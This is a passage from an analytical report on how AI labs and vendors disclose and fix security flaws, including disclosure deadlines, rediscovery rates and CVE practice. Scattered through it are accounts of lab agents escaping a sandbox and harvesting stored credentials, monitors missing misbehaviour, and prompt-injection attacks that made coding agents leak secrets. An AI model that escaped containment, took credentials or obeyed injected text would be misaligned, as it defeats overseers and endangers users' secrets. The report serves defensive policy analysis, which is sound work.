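The assessors may also find an infrastructure flaw by noticing that a model used it. METR will be able to search records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. An assessor with the same access in May could have read the agents' notes to one another and asked why the package server allowed them. But the assessor would have needed to have access at the right time, and a flaw in weight storage that no model had used would leave nothing in these records.

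To test infrastructure as well, assessors would have to hire people with different skills, because METR, Apollo and Transluce specialise in how models behave. Each new team would also need protection from attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Labs can remove some of that risk by making assessors work on lab equipment, as Anthropic does.

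A separate agreement with a security firm, on the publication terms that METR has with Anthropic, may therefore be the better option. The firm could withhold the details of an unfixed flaw and still tell the public which systems it tested, how long it spent and whether the lab fixed what it found.

### What assessors must do with a flaw they find

An assessor who finds a vulnerability needs rules for reporting it. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, lists minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce explains that, under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations.

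Transluce's policy is to tell the affected developer first. For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, it will generally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the flaw. Transluce may also warn the developers and hosts of other AI systems that might have the same flaw. It may give no advance notice to a company that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.

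These rules are sensible for a product that anyone can test, but they are much weaker inside a lab. The 60-day limit does not cover a research sandbox, because a sandbox is not a publicly available system. The policy also makes an exception for binding agreements, including non-disclosure agreements that Transluce signs in return for privileged access. In those cases, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

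If Transluce's team at OpenAI noticed a flaw in a package server that other labs also used, Transluce's ordinary policy would let it warn those labs. But under its agreement with OpenAI, the flaw would probably count as non-public information, and OpenAI could ask for it to be removed from the report. OpenAI could tell the vendor itself, as it told JFrog in July, but if it was slow, Transluce might have no right to tell the vendor instead.

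An access agreement could prevent this with one additional clause. The clause would let the assessor report a flaw in third-party software to its vendor after a short period, perhaps seven days, without naming the lab or describing its systems. The vendor could then start work on a fix for all its users.

### Employees as finders

Employees have the best view of internal systems, but what a team at OpenAI saw in May did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident. A lab needs a way to get such observations to someone who understands them and can stop a run.

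An ordinary security queue can handle employees' reports if it has a deadline and a named person who must respond. Employees also need a second route in case a manager dismisses the report. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, for example, promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy. That route works for a broken commitment, but an engineer who finds a strange file on a server may not think of it as a breach.

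The law helps only in serious cases. Ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal conduct, and an insecure sandbox is usually legal. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes further for AI. As enacted, it requires large developers of frontier models to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

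The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A flaw that might let someone steal a very dangerous model could qualify, but most sandbox flaws would not. Employees can also report breaches of the law. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of these reports, so an employee who takes a concern to METR cannot count on the law's protection.

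OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why that gap matters. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts.

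Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A lab needs to control sensitive information, especially details of unfixed vulnerabilities, and an employee can break a fair rule for good reasons. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Someone who notices a flaw next year and isn't sure they're allowed to talk to an assessor may well say nothing.

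The rules for assessors that OpenAI introduced five weeks later at least let some staff know what they are allowed to do, but Mowshowitz noted that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. A list of approved contacts works when the assessor already knows whom to ask. It is less useful for an unexpected discovery, because the engineer who sees something odd on a server may not be on the list.

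OpenAI could make an exception for containment by letting any employee tell an embedded assessor about a suspected flaw in a sandbox or in weight storage without asking permission first. The assessor would have to keep the report secret while the company investigated. The company would keep its control over publication, and an employee whose manager had ignored a warning would have someone else to tell.

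## How long should a flaw be kept secret while it is fixed?

Keeping a flaw secret gives the vendor time to build and test a fix, but it also stops customers from taking precautions, and an attacker may find the flaw in the meantime. Many finders therefore set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not a fix is ready. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced much shorter deadlines, because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

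### From 45 days to 90, and down to 30

In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish each vulnerability 45 days after it was first reported, even if the vendor had no patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets this limit. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely, because finders who see no progress often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

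Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. For over a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). From 2015, a vendor with a nearly finished fix could have up to 14 extra days. From 2021, users also had 30 days to install a fix before Project Zero released the details.

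In July 2025 Project Zero began publicly naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw itself. Willis (2025) explained that fixes were often delayed as they passed from one company to another. The maker of a chip driver might finish a fix months before phone makers passed it on to their customers. AI labs can face the same delay when they run a cloud company's sandbox built on the Linux kernel, because they aren't protected until the cloud company adopts the kernel's fix.

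In 2026 Project Zero went further, and it now publishes 90 days after the report in every ordinary case. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gave two main reasons: attackers can find flaws faster with AI, and they can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that withholding the details after the patch is released protects almost nobody.

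The change already matters, even though the limit is still 90 days. Under the old rule, if a vendor released a fix on day 90, the details came out on day 120. Now they come out the same day as the fix. If a vendor releases a fix on day 47, its users have until day 90 to install it before the details come out, instead of day 77. This gives vendors a reason to finish early, but once the limit is 30 days, even a fix on day 25 will leave users only five days to install it.

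Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their procedures. They also warned that a very short deadline could make vendors put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or lead some to give up on meeting it. The worry about priorities is reasonable, since Project Zero had acknowledged that some vendors put its reports first. Silvanovich hopes a gradual schedule will instead get vendors to speed up all their repairs.

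Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports only five exceptions to its disclosure deadlines in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, which were kept secret for 216 days. These processor flaws let programs read memory they should not have been able to reach. A similar flaw today would affect almost every sandbox, and no lab could replace its processors in a month.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise other vendors

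Anthropic's and OpenAI's outbound disclosure policies cover flaws that the labs find in other organisations' software. They don't limit how long either lab may take to fix flaws in its own software.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives vendors 30 days to fix critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days to fix the rest. These limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027 and replace a 90-day limit. A vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If a vendor does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will take the report to an outside coordinator. Anthropic previously waited 30 days, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days, down from 45.

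OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the vendor doesn't respond or is unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect people. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defended the lack of a deadline on the grounds that OpenAI's models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix properly.

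| Policy | Standard deadline | If attackers are using the flaw | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | By negotiation |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 7 days | Only in rare exceptions |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for others | 7 days | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
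| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | No limit |

OpenAI's policy lets vendors take the time they need, but gives a slow vendor little reason to hurry. OpenAI also buys software from some of the vendors it reports to, and may not want to embarrass them. A published deadline makes it easier for the finder of a flaw to be firm, because the finder can apply the same deadline to every vendor.

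OpenAI's policy explicitly covers flaws it finds while using someone else's product, as happened with JFrog's Artifactory. Anthropic's policy is less clear on this case. It covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. If a model unexpectedly breaks a commercial product during a test, Anthropic may not have had permission to test that product, and its policy is unclear about which deadline applies. The simplest fix would be to extend the ordinary deadline to accidental discoveries.

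The labs should also decide whether a model's use of a flaw counts as active exploitation. Project Zero's seven-day rule covers attacks on real users. Under a seven-day limit, the Artifactory flaw that gave OpenAI's agents administrator access would have become public two weeks before JFrog's advisory. An escape that reaches nobody outside the lab is weaker evidence of an attack, but other labs may be running models just as capable. A sensible response would be to ask the vendor for a temporary protection within seven days and keep the longer deadline for publishing the technical details.

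### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known measurement of how disclosure affects patching. It combines records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how long vendors took to patch flaws before and after public disclosure. It then estimates how disclosure changed the chance that a vendor without a patch would release one at any given moment, allowing for differences such as the severity of the flaw.

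Disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on a given day by nearly two and a half. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw, which suggests that their speed depends partly on who discloses it. A second dataset gave consistent results.

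This is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but it comes from what happens after disclosure, when attackers also know about the flaw. A deadline is meant to speed up repairs through the threat of disclosure alone. The data also date from the early 2000s, long before a model could draft a patch in minutes.

Project Zero's own records suggest that the threat of publication works. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The figures also don't show how many of those vendors could have fixed their flaws within 30 days.

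Anthropic's figures are less encouraging. By late November 2026 it had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The 12% is not a fair measure of how fast maintainers work, because some of the findings may be recent and Anthropic limits how many it sends to a project at once. Still, it suggests that flaws are now being found faster than people can check and install repairs.

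How quickly Anthropic reports flaws to maintainers also affects how long the flaws stay secret. If Anthropic holds a finding for 60 days before reporting it, a 30-day deadline still leaves the flaw secret for 90 days, and nobody is fixing it for the first 60. Anthropic should publish the average time between finding a flaw and reporting it.

A deadline also has to be enforced. In about June 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted ten Anthropic findings that had passed the old 90-day limit without publication, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. IT之家 reported that Anthropic has since given maintainers another 30 days for overdue high-severity and critical flaws, and plans to start publishing reports of unfixed flaws on 1 January 2027. Until then, it won't be clear whether Anthropic will enforce the shorter limits.

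### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

A long embargo would do little harm if nobody else would ever find the reported flaw. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw.

In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits held by a private research group. They estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. The flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. Ablon and Bogart could count only announced rediscoveries, so the true rate may have been higher.

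*Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, estimates that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are independently reported by at least one other person within a year. The estimate is based on records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software including Chrome, Firefox and Android. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days. These records are probably a better guide to a popular sandbox component, which many people examine at once, than RAND's collection, which came from specialists who may have kept flaws that were unusually hard to find.

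Capable models could raise these rates, mainly by making the search cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced in November 2026 that a single automated run costing $1.2 million had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. That is under $1,300 per flaw, less than many bug bounties pay. Models with similar training may also find the same flaws, so two companies searching the same program could end up with overlapping lists.

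In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one before the patches came out in October, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that someone else can find a flaw during an embargo even when the participants are trying hard to keep it secret.

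AI models could also make rediscovery less likely. If a program contains thousands of flaws and each model finds a different few hundred, two searchers will seldom find the same one. Patching hundreds at a time should also remove the flaws that are easiest to find. We do not yet have a good measurement of how often current models find the same flaws. Labs could provide one by comparing their lists after the fixes are out.

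### What a shorter embargo gains

A simple formula gives the chance that somebody else finds a flaw during an embargo:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

Here *r* is the yearly rate of rediscovery and *T* is the length of the embargo in years. At a rate of 0.06, close to RAND's estimate, a 90-day embargo gives *rT* = 0.06 × 90/365, or about 0.015, so the risk is about 1.5%. The middle row below uses 0.22, the top of Herr and colleagues' range. The last row uses 3, which means the next finder takes four months on average. That rate is an assumption about what capable models might do, and nobody has measured one that high.

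| Yearly rate | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.22 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 22% | 31% | 39% | 52% |

Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk by about one percentage point at the old rates (three and a half at the higher estimate) and by 30 points at the assumed rate. The case for Anthropic's and Project Zero's change therefore depends heavily on how much AI has raised *r*.

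The formula assumes the rate is the same for every flaw and stays constant over time. The Android data fit this poorly. If 20% of flaws have a second finder within 90 days, a constant rate would give about 26% within 120 days, but Herr and colleagues found only a little over 21%. Easy flaws are probably found again early, and a flaw gets no more reports once the vendor has fixed it.

The formula also leaves out whether the second finder is an attacker, whether someone leaks the secret, and whether an attacker knew about the flaw before the first report. Attackers often know about the flaws they exploit before anyone reports them. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* says Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days used by attackers in 2025. Patch Day Alert's *The patch window went negative. Now what?* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response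 business, put the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before disclosure on average. That average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited.

More importantly for an AI lab, the formula leaves out the risk after the embargo ends. Users then need time to install the fix, and if there is no fix, they are exposed until one arrives. Publishing on day 30 may reveal the flaw to everyone when there was only a 22% chance that anyone else knew about it.

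Suppose other people rediscover a flaw at a rate of 3 a year, all of them are attackers who use it immediately, and users install the fix the day it appears. Without a deadline, the vendor takes 60 days to fix the flaw. If the original finder waits for the fix before publishing, attackers can use the flaw for an average of about 13 days. If the finder publishes on day 30 and the vendor still takes 60 days, the average rises to 33 days. But if the deadline gets the vendor to finish by day 30, the average falls to about 3 days.

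On these assumptions, a 30-day deadline reduces exposure only if at least 69% of such vendors speed up enough to meet it. If only one in five second finders is an attacker, the figure rises to 93%. A short deadline is therefore useful mainly because it pushes vendors to fix flaws faster, and a finder who publishes while a vendor is still struggling in good faith to fix the flaw usually makes things worse.

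Project Zero used to have a good answer to this objection. It argued that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone able to do it could have found another flaw anyway. AI has weakened that argument. If attackers can reconstruct a flaw from a patch almost at once, they can also quickly use a detailed report about an unpatched flaw. AI progress therefore increases the risk from both long embargoes and missed deadlines.

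For most flaws in isolation infrastructure, Anthropic's combination seems better than Project Zero's. Thirty days puts pressure on the vendor, and the 14-day extension gives a vendor that has nearly finished a fix time to complete it. Grading by severity is also reasonable. Silvanovich objects that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, but it does change how much harm they can do, and a vendor with 50 reports has to fix some before others.

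Longer embargoes make sense when many organisations have to act together, or when the only fix is new hardware. According to IT之家, Anthropic makes allowances in both cases and will negotiate over flaws in critical infrastructure. A finder who agrees to a longer embargo should still publish the new date and the reason for it.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

The PHP flaws were one such case. By some estimates PHP runs on more than 70% of websites, so its maintainers could not just release a patch and hope everyone noticed. OpenAI coordinated the response for two months, then proposed a general procedure for critical flaws in very widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the procedure.

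The software's maintainers first confirm the flaw with researchers and technical partners, then build and test a fix. They also have frontier models attack the fix and look for related flaws. Next, a few affected organisations get early access. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, while a distributor adapts the patch for older versions. Government bodies join at the third stage. For PHP, they included the White House's AI task force and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

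Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators. The last stage begins when the patch comes out, and includes public guidance and continued help for those installing it. Throughout, the maintainers decide which organisations to tell early, considering how many others each one protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret.

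Testing a patch with the same kind of model that found the flaw clearly improves on the usual process. The early warnings are harder to judge. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. If 50 organisations know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will.

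Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reported that the PHP embargo held for most of the two months but broke down at the end. Companies rushed to install the patches on 21 October. That is a reasonably good result for a secret of this size, though Wiz's discovery shows that attackers could have found the flaw too.

OpenAI's plan sets no fixed length for the embargo. The participants reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs increase the danger. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long the embargo should be. An outer limit agreed at the start, perhaps 60 days, would keep the participants from extending the embargo whenever one of them was late. A participant who needed longer would have to persuade the others.

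### Should a lab stop using the component?

A lab that reports a flaw in the sandbox software it uses knows about the flaw before most other users. OpenAI's outbound policy requires a member of its disclosure team to check whether the company uses the affected product and, if so, to involve the relevant teams, but it doesn't require those teams to stop using the product.

A lab that has protected itself has less reason to press the vendor for a quick repair, while other users remain exposed. Project Zero avoids this by generally keeping its reports from the rest of Google until publication. An AI lab shouldn't copy that rule for its sandboxes, because the danger to outsiders may come from the lab's own models. A firm deadline for the vendor is a better way to protect other users.

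Secrecy also does little to protect a lab whose models are inside the sandbox. The yearly rates above describe people and companies around the world, most of them working on something else. An agent in a test environment works next to the faulty component, sometimes with instructions to look for vulnerabilities. It may find a way out within hours, as OpenAI's agents did after the July rebuild.

The lab should therefore suspend the component wherever it is the only barrier between a capable model and other people's systems. Suspension is less disruptive for a lab than for most users. Many websites went offline before the PHP patches came out and presumably lost business, whereas a lab that stops a cybersecurity test for three weeks loses some research time. Halting a large training run is much more expensive, so for those runs the lab should have a replacement component ready in advance.

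A lab can suspend a flawed system without switching everything off. Silvanovich urges vendors to consider protections other than patches, and some already disable the faulty part of a program temporarily. A lab can likewise disconnect the package server from the internet and load packages by hand, or put a second barrier around the server that doesn't depend on the same code. If the flaw is in weight storage, the lab can close the faulty access route without moving the weights.

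Before work restarts, someone should test the temporary protection with a model at least as capable as the one it has to contain. The lab must also keep the vulnerability report away from its agents. OpenAI restricts its disclosure mailing list to selected staff, but its agents obtained stored passwords and keys in July. A description of an unfixed flaw in their own sandbox would have been more useful to them than most of those credentials.

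## Do AI companies tell users what they have fixed?

A lab can fix a flaw in its own product without waiting for another vendor, but it then has to decide whether to tell users. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published flaws in three coding agents, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub (which Microsoft owns). All three companies had paid for his reports, but none had issued a CVE or an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

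The agents work inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects. They read text from strangers while holding the project's secrets, such as access keys. Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that an outsider could get each agent to reveal those secrets. The outsider may then be able to change the project's code or use its paid accounts. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* is the main source for the payments and replies below.

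| Company and product | Payment | Company's view | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical flaw | Blocked one of the agent's tools and revised the security notes in its documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Confirmed the finding | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | $500 | Known architectural limitation | None reported |

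Anthropic received its report in October 2025, rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid in November. Users learned what had been at risk about five months later, when Guan published the findings. GitHub at first replied that it could not reproduce the problem.

The repairs were also partial. Guan pointed out that Google's agent still had the same tools. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle, although he had not tried to fully bypass the fix. A warning is more useful when a repair is partial, because users can add their own protection. For example, a project could have taken its most valuable keys away from the agent.

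In May Guan described a flaw in the sandbox of Anthropic's Claude Code. Users can give this sandbox a list of approved internet addresses, but the flaw let code inside it reach others. Anthropic replied that its own staff had found the flaw first. According to the company's dates, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, it posted the fix publicly on 27 March and released it to users on 31 March, three days before Guan's report arrived. Anthropic therefore closed the report as a duplicate.

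Guan did not dispute those dates when he spoke to Lyons (2026) for *Even Claude agrees*, but he objected that Anthropic had published no advisory, CVE or changelog note. He thinks a broken sandbox is worse than none because its users believe they are protected.

Anthropic has done more since then. On 28 July it became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to issue CVEs, according to Callahan (2026), *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. It also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik to lead vulnerability disclosure. In August researchers presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that again put credentials at risk. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

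### What a CVE does for someone on an old version

A company that runs hundreds of programs usually checks them for known flaws with a scanner, which compares the installed versions with the affected versions listed in public CVE records. When the scanner finds a match, it alerts an administrator, who can then update the program. If the vendor issued no CVE for a flaw, the scanner won't flag the affected versions, even if the flaw is serious.

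Guan told The Register he knew that some users of the GitHub agents were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had set their systems to stay on it. Pinning is a common precaution against tampered updates, because it stops new releases from installing automatically before someone has checked them.

The CVE also has to name a product that users recognise. In November 2025 Anthropic fixed an earlier flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, which had allowed all outside traffic when instructed to block all of it. Anthropic assigned a CVE to the software library that contained the mistake, but refused Guan's request for one covering Claude Code because "The root cause is in the library." Assigning only one CVE per mistake is reasonable, since two can cause confusion, but many Claude Code users have never heard of the library. Anthropic could have kept the single CVE and published a Claude Code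 advisory that referred to it.

Users need a CVE less when their software updates itself. *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the software company GitLab's advisory database, describes a flaw that let Claude Code read a file and send its contents out without asking the user. People on the standard automatic updates got the fix without doing anything, and Anthropic withdrew support for the older versions. Users of a hosted service have nothing to install. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic fixed a flaw in hosted Claude that had let a hostile website obtain a user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026).

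However, an update protects users only after it is installed. A user whose keys leaked last month still needs to replace them, but won't learn that from an automatic update. The flaw Guan described in May had been in Claude Code for 162 days when Anthropic released the fix. He advised people who had used the affected setting on machines that held credentials to assume those credentials may have leaked at any time in that period. They could do that only if they knew about the flaw, so flaws in a self-updating tool still need an advisory, even if they may not need a CVE.

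### Which flaws get an advisory

Anthropic publishes many advisories for Claude Code. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counted 34 CVE records since 2025, and Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* listed 27 advisories. One covers a sandbox escape, rated 10 out of 10, that let files be written outside the user's workspace. Because Anthropic often tells users about flaws, its silence about Guan's findings was a choice about those particular flaws.

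OpenAI's public list seems much shorter. It includes a sandbox bypass in Codex from September 2025 and a flaw in the Atlas browser. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail*, a US government record, the Atlas flaw could have exposed browsing history and let an attacker open or close tabs. OpenAI rated its severity 6 out of 10.

A buyer cannot tell from these counts which agent is safer. Anthropic may have more flaws, more researchers looking for them or a lower threshold for publishing them. A buyer who picks the product with fewer CVEs may be rewarding a vendor for disclosing less.

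OpenAI's policy covers vulnerabilities "discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes", so it excludes flaws that the company's own staff find. Anthropic's handling of the May flaw had the same effect. The distinction makes little sense for users on an old version, who are equally exposed whether an employee or an outsider found the flaw. It also allows a lab with a good internal team to fix many serious flaws and publish almost nothing.

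There is also no technical reason to reserve CVEs for installed software. Since 2024, Microsoft has issued them for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. These records let customers see how often a service has had serious flaws.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was the customer rather than the vendor, and its reports led JFrog to publish CVEs. JFrog credited at least nine to OpenAI, eight in its July release of Artifactory and one, recorded by Lutra Security, in August. In the July release notes, relayed by ToolsLib (2026), JFrog warned that several of the flaws together could have critical consequences if anonymous access, which is off by default, was switched on. An administrator could use that warning to judge within minutes how urgent the upgrade was.

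The credits themselves are less informative. In MITRE's copy of one July record, for a flaw rated 8.8 out of 10, JFrog named an OpenAI employee as the finder and left the method of discovery as "unknown". Someone reading only that entry would not learn whether a person or a model had found the flaw, or whether agents had already used it. Prior use matters most to other customers, who have to decide how fast to upgrade. JFrog could have added a line about prior use without describing the method.

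Anthropic keeps a public ledger of this kind for flaws it finds in other people's open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had counted 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories among its findings. A similar ledger for its own products, including flaws its staff found, would address most of Guan's complaint.

### When a company says the behaviour is intended

Vendors sometimes reply that a reported behaviour is not a vulnerability. A news article carried by ThreatCluster criticized AI companies for calling flaws in their products "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". Piao and colleagues took the title of their study from a similar argument, that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. The argument can be right. For example, a coding agent that can run programs can run harmful ones, and a vendor can't remove that risk without removing the feature.

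A company can defend a design and still notify users, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. When started in a new folder, Claude Code asked users whether they trusted the files there. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, the question did not make clear that answering yes would let Claude Code execute those files without asking again. After a researcher reported this, Anthropic rewrote the warning to explain it, published an advisory and thanked the researcher.

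That case suggests asking two questions. Did the vendor tell users what the product would be able to do when they had to decide? Did the product then stay within those limits? If both answers are yes, the behaviour is a product choice, even if an unwise one. A product that goes beyond its stated limits has a vulnerability, whether or not a complete fix exists. If the product worked as designed but the vendor explained it badly, the explanation is the flaw, and people who relied on it need to hear about the correction.

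GitHub's reply to Guan is harder to judge. GitHub could argue that Copilot is supposed to read whatever users assign to it, and that a user had to assign the hostile text manually for the attack to work. It is debatable how well GitHub had explained the risk at that point. It is clearer that the attack exposed a vulnerability, because it got past a secret filter and a network firewall that were meant to keep secrets from leaking. That is true even though the underlying weakness of language models is a known limitation. Issuing a CVE might have been awkward without a fixed version to recommend, but GitHub could still have published an advisory telling users to keep valuable keys away from the agent.

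A vendor could try to pass this test by promising almost nothing. When a vendor's promises are vague, it is fairer to ask what an ordinary user would expect, for example that a coding assistant will not publish their passwords.

Some disagreements will remain. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* describes a flaw in Claude Code that could let a malicious file path run commands, and marks the record "Disputed". A disputed record is better than none, because users can see the disagreement and take precautions.

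### What a vendor gains and loses by speaking

The best-known evidence on the cost of disclosure comes from share prices. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2007) collected vulnerability reports from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, then compared each vendor's share price after the news with the price predicted from the wider market. Vendors lost an average of about 0.6% of their value, or $860 million, per announcement. The loss was larger when no patch was available that day, which gives vendors a reason to finish the fix before announcing the flaw.

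The two averages imply companies worth about $143 billion, so very large vendors account for much of the dollar figure. The flaws had also attracted press attention, which most flaws never do. Later work by Alejandro Hernández of the security firm IOActive found that the effect on share prices varies widely and rarely lasts, according to Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?*. An ordinary advisory probably lowers a vendor's share price by far less than 0.6%.

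A further result is less comfortable. A summary of Telang and Wattal's work reports that vendors fared no better when they announced a flaw themselves than when a third party did, and concludes that they are better off hiding the fix in a new version. Simple arithmetic shows when that follows. Suppose an announcement costs the vendor *L*, an outsider will reveal a silent fix with probability *q*, and the vendor then loses an extra *C* for having kept quiet. Silence is cheaper if

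*q* × (*L* + *C*) < *L*

If *C* is zero, silence has a lower expected loss than disclosure whenever there is any chance that the company won't be caught. If concealment doubles the loss, so that *C* equals *L*, silence has the lower expected loss only while the chance of exposure is below 50%. Telang and Wattal's result suggests that *C* is low, but they compared flaws by who announced them, not by whether a vendor was caught fixing one silently. Guan's publicity shows that AI companies can be caught, but nobody seems to have measured how much they lose when they are.

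Anthropic was approaching a stock listing in the autumn of 2026, and bad news could lower what investors would pay for its first shares. This gave it a reason to avoid embarrassing advisories. It also had a stronger reason than usual not to be caught hiding something, because a company selling shares has to describe its risks in securities filings. There is no public evidence that the listing affected its decisions about Claude Code. The handling that Guan criticised began a year earlier, and the CVE for the August flaws came only a few months before the listing.

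Liability also gives vendors reasons both to publish advisories and to withhold them. A customer who loses data could quote an advisory as an admission, or argue that a vendor who stayed silent had failed to warn. Software contracts usually limit such claims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property. It would not help a company whose access keys leaked through a coding agent.

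Being open about flaws can help a company commercially. JFrog praised OpenAI for speaking openly about the Hugging Face incident, and presented JFrog's own quick fixes as a reason for customers to trust it. JFrog is a supplier with an interest in the relationship, but its praise shows that both companies expected openness to be well received. The benefit depends on customers being able to tell a vendor that discloses more flaws from one that has more flaws. Large buyers could help by asking vendors for their disclosure rules as well as their CVE counts.

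### When silence protects users

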